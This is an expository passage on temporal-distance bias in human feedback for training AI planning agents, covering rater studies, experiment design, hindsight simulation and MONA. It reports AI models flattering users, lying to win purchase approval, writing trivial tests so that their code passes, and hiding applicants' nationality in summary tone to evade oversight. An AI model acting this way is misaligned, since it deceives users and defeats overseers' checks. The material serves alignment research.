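The error can be larger when the date and the type of plan are correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats reward learning as a causal problem, and notes that the usual methods assume no hidden factor influences both which outputs people see and which they prefer. A missing date could easily be such a factor. Suppose wetlands in the data always take fifteen years and walls always take one, and raters who would otherwise split evenly choose the wetland only 43% of the time because of the delay, roughly the drop implied by Barnfield's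 survey of policy choices. A reward model trained without dates would score wetlands lower whatever their delay. After training with β at 0.1, the system would offer the wetland plan only about 6% of the time, even to a town that could finish it next year.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. To detect the problem, they use a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something outside the input is affecting people's choices. They tested the model on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish the two. In one version, the text explained 53% of the variation in scores,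 compared with 89% and 77% when they trained the model on each kind of rating separately.

A mix of dates would be much harder to detect than the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a shift from 50% to 53.6% is so small. If every comparison in the data concerned plans for fifteen years ahead, the shift would be the same throughout and the method could not detect it.

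## What studies of feedback on AI systems show and how to test for a distance effect

The experiments on temporal distance mostly used questions about everyday actions, moral stories or public policies. Studies of people rating AI outputs are closer to the problem, but the outputs are usually short answers with no long-run consequences, and none of the studies varies when an outcome occurs. They are still useful for comparing a small distance effect with other influences on raters.

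### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people described what they wanted from AI systems and then rated answers from 21 language models. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 rated answers from 1,396 of the participants. Before the conversations, each person had scored the importance of several qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. The researchers tested whether people who cared more about a quality also gave more credit to answers that had it.

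The result depended on how they measured the quality. One method counted features of the text. For "factual and informative", a program counted numbers and capitalized words. Another method used other participants' opinions of the language model that had written the answer.

Suppose Ruth ranks factuality one standard deviation higher among her priorities than Daniel does. If other people see the model that wrote an answer as one standard deviation more factual, Ruth's rating of the answer should rise by 0.85 points more than Daniel's on the 100-point scale. If the answer instead scores one standard deviation higher on the text count, the extra rise is 0.00, with both figures averaged over seven qualities. The link with other people's opinions disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't just reflect everyone liking the better models.

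Length, which did not appear in the survey, had the most weight of any feature. Among answers to the same request, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Phrases urging caution added only 0.05 points, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100.

Chen and colleagues consider these results compatible with construal-level theory. Survey questions are about answers in general, which may encourage abstract thinking, whereas a rating concerns one particular text. People may sincerely want factual answers but then rate long ones higher, and the participants tended to perceive long answers as more factual. Similarly, a rater could say that feasibility matters most and still prefer the longer flood plan.

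However, there are simpler explanations. Counting capital letters is a poor way to measure factuality, so the 0.00 may mean only that the program measured the wrong thing. An average of many people's opinions is also less noisy than a count from a single answer. The study describes manipulating psychological distance as the direct test of the construal account, but it didn't run that test.

One of their results could help developers whether or not the theory holds. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and also knowing how they ranked their abstract priorities did not detectably improve predictions of that weight. Developers might therefore learn more about how raters will judge the wetland by asking what they would do if ten of the forty landowners refused than by asking how much they value feasibility.

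### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants in the original PRISM study back almost two years later, and 530 took part. The researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave. Although most now used AI far more often, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and people who return to a study may be unusually consistent. Even so, the result suggests general preferences about AI answers can last for two years. It doesn't show whether people would judge a plan the same way if its outcome were two years further off.

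The researchers had also trained language models on the 2023 ratings. In the first round of each conversation, participants chose among answers from four models without knowing which was which. They picked the original model 22.0% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, and a version adapted to their own ratings 31.8% of the time. The old feedback was therefore still useful, though most of the gain came from training on feedback from many people.

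Training also strengthened two behaviors that may not serve users well. On a ten-point scale, the trained models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 higher for trying to build a personal relationship with the user. Participants rated conversations with more of either behavior higher. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term consequences but didn't measure them.

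Length mattered here too. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. The distance effect in the flood example, where 53.6% of raters choose the wetland, is 0.145 in log-odds. The logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45, so about 32 extra characters, or five or six words, are associated with an equally large shift. Longer answers may also contain better content, and 32 characters would matter less in a two-hundred-page plan than in answers of about 300 characters. But in an experiment on dates, a small difference in wording could easily look like a distance effect.

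### How quick approval contributed to a flattering model

OpenAI has described one case in which biased feedback affected a widely used system. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

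OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

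Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the model had been trained partly to get users' approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. If raters shared a distance effect, a developer could make the same mistake by training a planning agent on their choices and then asking similar raters whether the agent had improved.

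The episode gives general support to premises 4 and 5, because a bias in people's feedback probably did reach a deployed model and change its behavior. But it provides little evidence about a distance effect. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish how much each contributed. Approval of agreeable answers also pushes a model in the same direction across very many conversations, whereas a later date might favor different kinds of plans in different requests. And users were reacting to the text in front of them, so the problem could arise even if temporal distance had no effect on how they thought.

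### How AI judges handle early and late outcomes

AI judges may respond to dates differently from the way people do. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four conversations that person had ranked. Its rankings closely matched the human ones on average but were much less accurate for individuals. It identified the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 68.8% for a prediction from the person's own numerical ratings. A good match on average is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge reacts as people do to a particular detail, such as a date.

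Several studies have tested how models choose between early and late rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The models discounted later rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. The human discount rate, k, was about 0.013 per day, which means a reward loses half its value in 77 days. For the models, k was below 0.005, so a reward would take more than 200 days to lose half its value. A panel of such models acting as judges might give more weight to the wetland's late benefits than human raters would.

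The models sometimes chose a later reward even when it made no sense. In another test, the researchers offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline for the result. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, made the right choice at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached that rate with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

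Other studies disagree about how models discount. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models discount exponentially instead of hyperbolically. If so, postponing both flood plans by ten years would not reverse an AI judge's preference, though it could reverse a person's. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to delays and rewards in the orderly way that any standard theory of discounting requires. A developer would therefore have to test the particular judge in use.

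Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured the internal activity of seven models given scenarios with horizons from one day to 500 years. A horizon's position on an internal scale was roughly proportional to the logarithm of its length, much like the pattern Trope and Liberman suggested for people's felt distance. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, found similar compression when larger models judged how far apart calendar years were. Neither result shows that a later date changes a model's judgment of a plan, and Gupta and Shenk report a gap between how models encode a horizon and how they use it.

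Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether changing such a representation changes choices. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it advised users on money. Without this change, the model favored a delayed sum only when it was at least about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong push toward the long term lowered this ratio to 1.1, and an equally strong push toward the short term raised it to 8.3.

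The difference Mráz and Shenk used may not represent time alone. They warn that the long-term answers in their data were often more abstract and the short-term ones more practical. In one example, a system has failed, and the short-term answer is to contain the damage while the long-term answer is to redesign the system. Their method therefore can't separate time from abstraction, and the same difficulty arises with human raters. If an AI judge has learned to associate late dates with broad, strategic language, it might rate plans for the distant future higher when they use such language, a possibility the money choices didn't test.

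### Whether AI judges favor abstract descriptions

Construal researchers have given language models some of their own tests. UNSW BusinessThink's *How ChatGPT bias affects product recommendations* describes work by Sam Kirshner, who repeatedly asked GPT-4 to choose between descriptions like those in the Behavior Identification Form. GPT-4 consistently chose descriptions of an action's purpose, such as "getting organized" rather than "writing things down". When pricing laptops, it also favored power over light weight, which Kirshner interprets as favoring desirability over feasibility. *Using large language models to generate silicon samples* (Sarstedt, 2024) summarizes Kirshner's finding as showing that the model emphasizes goals over means more than people do.

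An AI judge that favors desirability at every date would lean toward the wetland, as an idealistic adviser would, without showing a distance effect. GPT-4 may also have chosen the abstract descriptions because they sound more pleasant.

The tendency doesn't extend to every task. Cahalane and Kirshner (2025), in *ChatGPT and CLT*, showed ChatGPT large letters made of small ones. It mostly identified the small letters, while people mostly identified the large ones, so ChatGPT was more concrete than people by the theory's standards. Yoo and Lee (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Abstract Thinking Patterns*, told two small LLaMA-2 models to think about why one would do a task or how to do it, then used a program to score how concrete their essays were. The instructions made a clear difference in only two of four comparisons. None of these studies reports changing the date of an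 event.

The training data of language models probably also includes descriptions of the experiments that researchers repeat on them. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested models for human illusions about time and examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. In 38.6% of cases, the reasoning mentioned psychological research or a named theory, although the instructions never asked for this. The model made much the same choices when it didn't mention them, so it may not have been copying the published answer. Still, a model that chooses as construal-level theory predicts may have learned the prediction from its training data.

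### An experiment that changes only the date

We found no experiment that gives raters the same AI outputs and changes only the date of the outcomes, though our search was not exhaustive. The nearest human preference data we found come from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each of 1,864 dialogues between a user and an AI agent three different time gaps before the user's last message. At least five people then judged whether the agent should look up fresh information or answer from what it already knew. Only the timestamp changed, which is the right kind of control. But the gap lay in the past and was a good reason to change the answer, because yesterday's stock price, for example, is out of date.

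A similar method would work for plans. Researchers would write several hundred pairs of plans for different requests, with one plan in each pair more desirable and the other more feasible. For the flood pair, half of the raters would read that the benefits of both plans begin next year, and the other half that they begin in fifteen years. The rest of the text would stay the same, including the number of pages. Both versions would also say that the council can't approach the landowners or begin work until a year before the benefits start, so that the later version doesn't give the town extra time to prepare.

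The researchers would vary two other things independently of the date:

- **Probability.** Half of the texts would state each plan's chance of completion, taken from records of similar schemes, and half would leave raters to estimate it.
- **Detail.** Half would describe the work briefly, and half would take the reader through the talks with the landowners and the construction of the wall.

With two dates, this gives eight versions of each pair. A computer would randomly choose the version and which plan appears first. No rater would see the same pair twice. Raters would judge some pairs at each date, so that a person's fondness for ambitious plans affects judgments at both dates equally. A separate group would see only one date, in case seeing both makes people guess the purpose of the study.

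Some pairs should have the same mix of qualities, like the large and small wetlands, so that any shift in how raters weigh those qualities cancels out. If the date still changes raters' choices, something other than that shift is affecting them.

After choosing, raters would score each plan out of ten, estimate its chance of completion and describe it in a sentence. These questions would come after the choice because asking them first could change how raters think about the plans. Someone who doesn't know the date would classify each description as a purpose or a means, as Liberman and Trope did in 1998. This would measure abstraction and evaluation on the same plan, which the studies behind premises 1 and 2 rarely did. A final question would check whether raters remember the date, since more than a fifth of participants in the multilab experiment on time did not.

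The experiment needs both lay and expert raters. People who have managed flood projects know what forty consents involve, even from a brief description. If laypeople overlook the consents because they can't picture them, experts should show a smaller distance effect. But experts should also show the effect if distance prompts abstract thinking out of habit, as the theory claims. Experts' choices wouldn't automatically be correct, but a developer could compare the groups to judge whether hiring experts is likely to help.

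### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Suppose p₁ is the share of raters who choose the wetland in the next-year version and p₂ is the share in the fifteen-year version. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons needed for each date is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If raters split evenly on the next-year version, the formula gives these numbers:

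| Share choosing the wetland in the fifteen-year version | Comparisons needed for each date |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 39,000 |
| 53.6% | about 3,000 |
| 58% | about 600 |
| 62% | about 265 |

An experiment with 265 comparisons for each date could therefore detect the effect Sánchez and colleagues found, if that effect carried over fully to plans. It would usually miss an effect the size of the multilab result. Detecting the 51% that a weaker link between abstraction and evaluation implies would take a very large study, and an effect that small may not be worth the expense.

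The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and that every pair of plans is equally sensitive to the date. Both assumptions are optimistic. In the multilab study, a later date had opposite effects for different actions. Suppose the true effect averages 3.6 percentage points but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 3,000 comparisons for each date spread over 60 pairs, the chance of detecting the average effect falls from 80% to about 51%, because those 60 pairs may be unrepresentative. With 600 pairs, the chance is about 76%, so writing more plans can help more than recruiting more people.

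Finding out why the date matters takes more data than finding out whether it does. If stating the probabilities completely removes a 3.6-point effect, researchers must measure the date's effect both with and without the probabilities to show this, which requires about 24,000 comparisons in total instead of 6,000. The raters would cost about £24,000 if each comparison took five minutes and they earned the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid their participants. A large developer could afford that, but comparing two-hundred-page plans would take far longer than five minutes, so the main experiment would have to use summaries.

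Few projects could recruit enough flood engineers for a test on that scale. Twenty-seven experts each judging 20 pairs would provide 540 comparisons, roughly enough to detect a shift to 62%. If this smaller test detected no effect, experts could still be subject to a weaker one.

### What different results would mean

Abstraction would be the best explanation if the wetland's score rose and the wall's fell, raters described the plans more often by their purpose, and their estimates of completion stayed the same. A rise in the wetland's share without this pattern would still matter to a developer, but it would not confirm construal-level theory.

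Discounting shrinks a favorite's lead, so evenly matched pairs can't reveal it. The researchers would need pairs with a clear favorite, whose share of choices might fall from 73% to 68% at the 2% annual discount rate used earlier. Detecting that drop would take about 1,300 comparisons for each date. Careless reading could also push choices toward an even split, but there is no obvious reason it would lower both plans' scores, as discounting would. To measure how much delay alone counts against a plan, the researchers could show an extra group of raters pairs in which the wetland's date moves, the wall's date stays fixed, and both plans provide equal years of protection.

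If the shift disappears when raters see trustworthy probabilities, it probably came from their forecasts, which could still be correct. To check the forecasts, the researchers could include anonymized plans from past decades and compare raters' estimates with what towns completed. They could also give some raters a more polished version of one plan with the same facts, to test whether polish affects ratings more at the later date.

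An estimate near zero would also be informative, because it would make an average shift of 3.6 percentage points unlikely. With 3,000 comparisons for each date, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, or wider if the effect varies between pairs. The researchers would still have to check each type of plan separately, because a shift toward ambitious flood defenses and a shift away from ambitious railways could cancel out.

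### Running the same test on AI judges and reward models

The pairs of plans would also work for testing AI judges, at much lower cost. Asking one model about the flood plans 3,000 times would measure precisely how it judges those two plans but reveal little about plans in general, so the test still needs hundreds of pairs. Each pair should appear in both orders because position strongly affected Qwen3-4B. The plans should also look like ordinary work documents instead of famous psychology experiments, so that a model is less likely to recall the published result.

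Reward models are easier still to test because they give each plan a numerical score. A developer can score the wetland and the wall with next year's date, score them again with the later date, and measure how much the gap between the scores changes. If the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry scale, an average change of 0.145 in favor of the more desirable plans would match a shift among raters from 50% to 53.6%. If the gap barely changes across hundreds of varied pairs, the reward model has not learned a general distance effect, even if its raters showed one.

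A change in the gap might not come from the raters, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already associates the distant future with certain kinds of language. To find the source, they could train a second reward model on the same comparisons with the dates shuffled among the requests. If the gap responds to the date just as strongly in the second model, the effect came from the language model and not from human feedback.

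## Rating after the outcome and other ways to collect feedback

A developer that finds that dates distort raters' judgments can change how it collects feedback. For example, raters could see how a plan turns out before they judge it, or leave the forecasting to someone else. Each change corrects only some distortions, and some changes add new biases.

### How hindsight simulation works

Hindsight feedback is a judgment that a rater gives after seeing the consequences. Developers can't wait fifteen years to see how a flood plan turns out, so Liang and colleagues proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their method has four steps:

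1. The AI system gives a user advice.
2. The user, who may be a person or another AI model, acts on it.
3. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result.
4. An evaluator looks at both the advice and the result and then gives a rating.

The developer trains the system on these ratings in the usual way. The purpose is to stop the advice from influencing the forecast behind the rating. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate these values:

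Foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s)

Each sum covers every possible state of the world s, and EU(s) is the user's expected utility in that state. The probability b(s) is the evaluator's estimate after reading the advice, while P(s) comes from the world model.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a particular set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely claims that it does, which raises the shopper's estimate of the probability from 50% to 90%. The foresight value of the purchase rises from 0 to 0.8, so training on it rewards the lie. The world model's estimate is 10% whatever the chatbot says, so the hindsight value is −0.8. An honest answer that led the shopper to buy nothing would be worth 0, so training on hindsight value favors honesty. The world model can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them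 by persuading the shopper, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

### What the shopping experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the judge. The simulated customer chose among three options, and only the chatbot could see all the options' features.

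The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for a television when a suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

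| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so a true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked a feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. After hindsight training, customers were less satisfied but made better purchases, and most of the improvement remained with the smaller, less accurate simulator.

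The human study, with 200 participants, gave a similar result. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average true utility of −0.16, and 64% regretted their purchase. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, the average was 0.43 and 23% had regrets. Satisfaction with the hindsight-trained chatbot hardly changed when people learned the outcome (3.69 before and 3.71 after). Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer with only immediate ratings would have had little reason to prefer the hindsight-trained one.

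The evidence that the AI judge can stand in for people is weaker. It agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but a judge that agreed only 75% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

Hindsight training also failed in its own way. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a suitable model for $950 and didn't mention another suitable one for $770. The judge had seen only how the purchase turned out, not the cheaper one the customer missed. Similarly, a rater who sees only how the wetland turned out can't tell whether the wall would have done better.

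*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the shopping task again and varied whether the product had the required feature, lacked it or came with no information about it. The study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make assistants more likely to state things without regard for the truth. This supports the diagnosis of Liang and colleagues, but the study did not test their remedy.

### Why a wetland is harder to simulate than a television

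Whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer buys it, so the world model only had to reveal an existing fact. To simulate the results of a flood plan, it would have to predict fifteen years of negotiations, budgets and weather. The world model would then be doing the forecasting instead of the rater, and its errors would affect the rating.

With the chances of completion used earlier, 40% for the wetland and 70% for the wall, the plans are worth 3.2 and 3.5 points on average. If the wetland is completed in 44% of the world model's simulations instead of 40%, it averages more points than the wall. Running more simulations wouldn't correct this, because they would all share the same error.

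Simulation also protects less against persuasive wording when the output is a plan. In the shop example, the world model needed only the customer's purchase as input. To simulate a flood plan, it needs the plan's contents, and a confident paragraph about the landowners could influence its prediction. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the world model only a list of the plan's actions.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps shrinks as N grows. As a share of the largest possible difference in value between two courses of action, the error is at most:

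γ^(N+1)

Here γ is the share of value that remains after each step of delay. With yearly steps and a 2% discount, γ is 0.98. A simulation that covers this year and the next fifteen could miss 72% of the possible difference, and getting that below 10% would require simulating about 113 years. That is a worst case, but the wetland comes close because its benefits only begin in year fifteen, so a simulation that stopped there would show forty negotiations and almost no protection from floods.

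More recent work deals with somewhat longer delays. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) describes a supply-chain agent that might sign a cheap contract months before new tariffs make it costly. A language model scores each action immediately and again after later events, and the agent trains on the revised score. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents go through weeks of replayed real events and receive a daily record of their past commitments and their results. A developer could replay old flood projects in the same way and see real fifteen-year outcomes without waiting, though only for projects that towns attempted.

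Real records can also reveal a simulator's mistakes. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones, describes the differences in words, and uses those descriptions to improve the simulation. Similar comparisons could show whether a world model's simulated landowners are too agreeable.

### Outcome bias

Knowing the result can also distort judgment through outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. In 1988, the psychologists Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions and found this bias even though the students said outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment.

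Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the experiment online with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Each participant learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and then rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3.

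| Who made the decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The odds were the same in every version and favored operating. If survivors live to 70 on average, the man can expect 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Forty-four participants said the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count, yet their ratings differed by 0.75 points depending on the outcome (d = 0.64, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

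These effects are about eight to eleven times as large as the best estimate for temporal distance, so hindsight feedback could replace a small bias with a much bigger one. But the replication used only one medical story, and the effect may be weaker for other decisions.

Whether outcome bias does harm also depends on what raters have to judge. A low score for a failed wetland is correct if they are judging the result, and average scores over many simulations can approximate the plan's expected value. But if they are judging the plan, they should consider the odds and ignore luck. A real failure is some evidence that the odds were worse than they looked, but a single simulated failure is much weaker evidence because it is a random draw from odds already built into the world model.

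### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is a related mistake in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. A rater who learns that three landowners refused may decide that any competent planner would have expected them to.

The evidence for hindsight bias is less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment (890 participants, d = 0.60) and two failed ones. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* adds a successful replication of a related 1977 experiment (608 participants, d = 0.40). In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. But the same people rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it, which is the opposite of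 hindsight bias.

Asking raters to judge as if they didn't know the outcome may reduce hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%, which fell to 49.22% when they were given this instruction. The drop was about as large as the usual bias. Raters of simulated flood plans could receive the same instruction, although the experiment didn't test whether it also reduces outcome bias.

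### Showing several simulated outcomes

If raters saw several possible futures for each plan, they could see how much of any one result was luck. Baron and Hershey's experiment is weak evidence that this could work. Their participants saw the same decision with both a good and a bad outcome, and some gave it the same rating each time because they remembered their first answer. For the heart operation, the outcome's effect on ratings was 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, about half the size of the effects in the replication or less. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes from such different designs, and neither study used simulated futures.

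A stronger reason to show several outcomes is mathematical. Suppose raters compare one simulated future for each flood plan and pick the better result. The wetland wins whenever it is completed, which happens 40% of the time. The wall wins when it is completed and the wetland isn't, which happens 42% of the time. Neither plan is completed in the other 18%. If raters split those cases evenly, the wetland wins 49% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the wall only slightly higher. If raters instead see ten futures for each plan and compare the totals, the wetland wins about 41% of comparisons.

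Single futures are even worse at showing rare disasters. A wall might be worth 6 points in 90% of futures but −50 in the other 10%, when it collapses during a flood. Its average value is 0.4 points, while a wetland is always worth 5. Yet the wall wins 90% of the comparisons of single futures, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward 2.2 points ahead. Raters who see ten futures have a 65% chance of seeing at least one collapse, and those who see thirty have a 96% chance.

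Raters could then give one vivid collapse too much weight. Telling them how many simulated futures end in collapse may help, but they would still have to combine the good and bad results in their heads.

### Separating forecasts from values

Another option is to divide the work. Experts or AI models estimate how likely each outcome is, and raters say only how good each outcome would be. The developer then calculates the value of a plan:

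Value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Each p is the forecast probability of an outcome, and each v is the raters' average score for it.

For the flood plans, forecasters would estimate the chances of completion, and raters would score the completed projects, giving the wetland 8 and the wall 5. The wall would again lead by 3.5 to 3.2. Raters never have to decide how much the risk of a refusal should count, because the 40% already includes it. This leaves much less opportunity for abstraction to bias the comparison toward the wetland. The 40% doesn't account for the staff time needed to collect the consents, so the description of the outcome should include it.

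Distance could still affect how raters value the completed projects. If it raised both scores by the same proportion, the wall would stay ahead. If it raised only the wetland's score, the wetland would win only if that score passed 8.75. Developers can also describe the outcomes without dates and apply a discount rate afterwards. They would then have to choose the rate openly instead of adopting the raters' impatience.

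This method's weak point is its forecasts, which usually get less accurate as the horizon grows. Suppose a forecaster has no systematic bias but is typically off by 10 percentage points for each plan. Because the two plans are close in value, the forecaster would wrongly rank the wetland first about 38% of the time. Averaging ten independent forecasters would cut this to about 16%, but it wouldn't remove any optimism they shared.

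*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could get better predictions from a prediction market or a research team. It also warns that forecasters may correctly predict that a plan will score well without mentioning that it will do so in a way nobody wants. For example, forecasters asked only whether the wetland will be completed may give high odds to a plan that bullies the landowners. Raters who see only that forecast would then reward the bullying without knowing about it.

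### Stating the date and the practical steps

An easier change is to give the date and main practical steps of every plan in a standard format, so that raters and the reward model all get the same date.

The steps are meant to make the plan less abstract. A wetland plan might schedule forty letters for the spring and meetings for the summer, and include what the town will do if five owners refuse. Trope and Liberman's claim about practice talks and simulated interviews suggests that working through these steps could make a distant plan more concrete. The evidence is indirect, since those activities involve much more than reading.

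This remedy can also overcorrect. Suppose a later date has raised a rater's weight on desirability from 50% to 60%, which puts the wetland ahead by 0.6 points. If the schedule makes the obstacles so prominent that the weight falls to 40%, the wall leads by 0.6 points instead, an equally large error in the other direction.

The agent usually writes the steps, so it could make them sound easier than they are. Extra detail also makes a plan longer, and raters tend to reward length. Both plans should therefore have summaries of the same length, and someone who knows flood projects should check that neither leaves out a major obstacle.

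### Asking for the same judgment twice

One way developers can collect judgments at two dates is to change the date in the plan and ask again, preferably weeks later so that raters don't just repeat their first answer. If a rater switches from the wall to the wetland, the developer knows that the comparison is unreliable but not which answer is better. Averaging the answers would only halve an error that appears at one of the dates. Sending these cases to experts may be more useful, and reserving experts for them would keep costs down.

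The other way is to keep the plan unchanged and ask the rater again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this for ordinary conversations with chatbots. It prompts users to rate an answer right away and again when they open an email that seems related. In a two-week trial with eight people, 71 conversations received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

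Trust in the answers fell in 32 ratings and rose in 8. The average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Participants mostly attributed the changes to having used the advice or checked it elsewhere, not to the passage of time. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from a colleague that it no longer existed.

The trial shows that delayed ratings can capture information that immediate ones miss, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and only trust changed significantly. With five independent tests, there is a 23% chance of at least one significant result by luck. Being asked the same questions repeatedly may also have affected participants' answers, since one said it had made her more critical of the chatbot's praise.

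For a fifteen-year plan, a second rating after two days would show whether the rater had changed their mind, but it would reflect almost none of the plan's consequences. A rating after two years might reflect whether the landowners had agreed, and much of the wetland's risk depends on their agreement. But by then the developer would probably have replaced the AI system several times.

### Rewarding one step at a time

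So far, raters have judged a finished plan. An agent that works on a project for months can also influence the evidence people later use to judge its work. Suppose the agent surveys the landowners and then writes a plan, which the council judges partly by the survey. If training rewards the agent for the final result, it may learn to ask leading questions that make the landowners seem willing.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to remove this incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward r₁ and with the later rewards r₂, r₃ and so on:

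r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score A₁, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the long run:

r₁ + A₁

The agent's reward for the survey would then depend on whether the overseer thinks the survey is good, so the agent would gain nothing if leading questions made its later plan look better.

To test this, the researchers had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. With MONA, it received less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

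In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to approve the loans. The data made nationality useful for getting a high score. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, but the model trained with MONA did not. For example, the model with ordinary training described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

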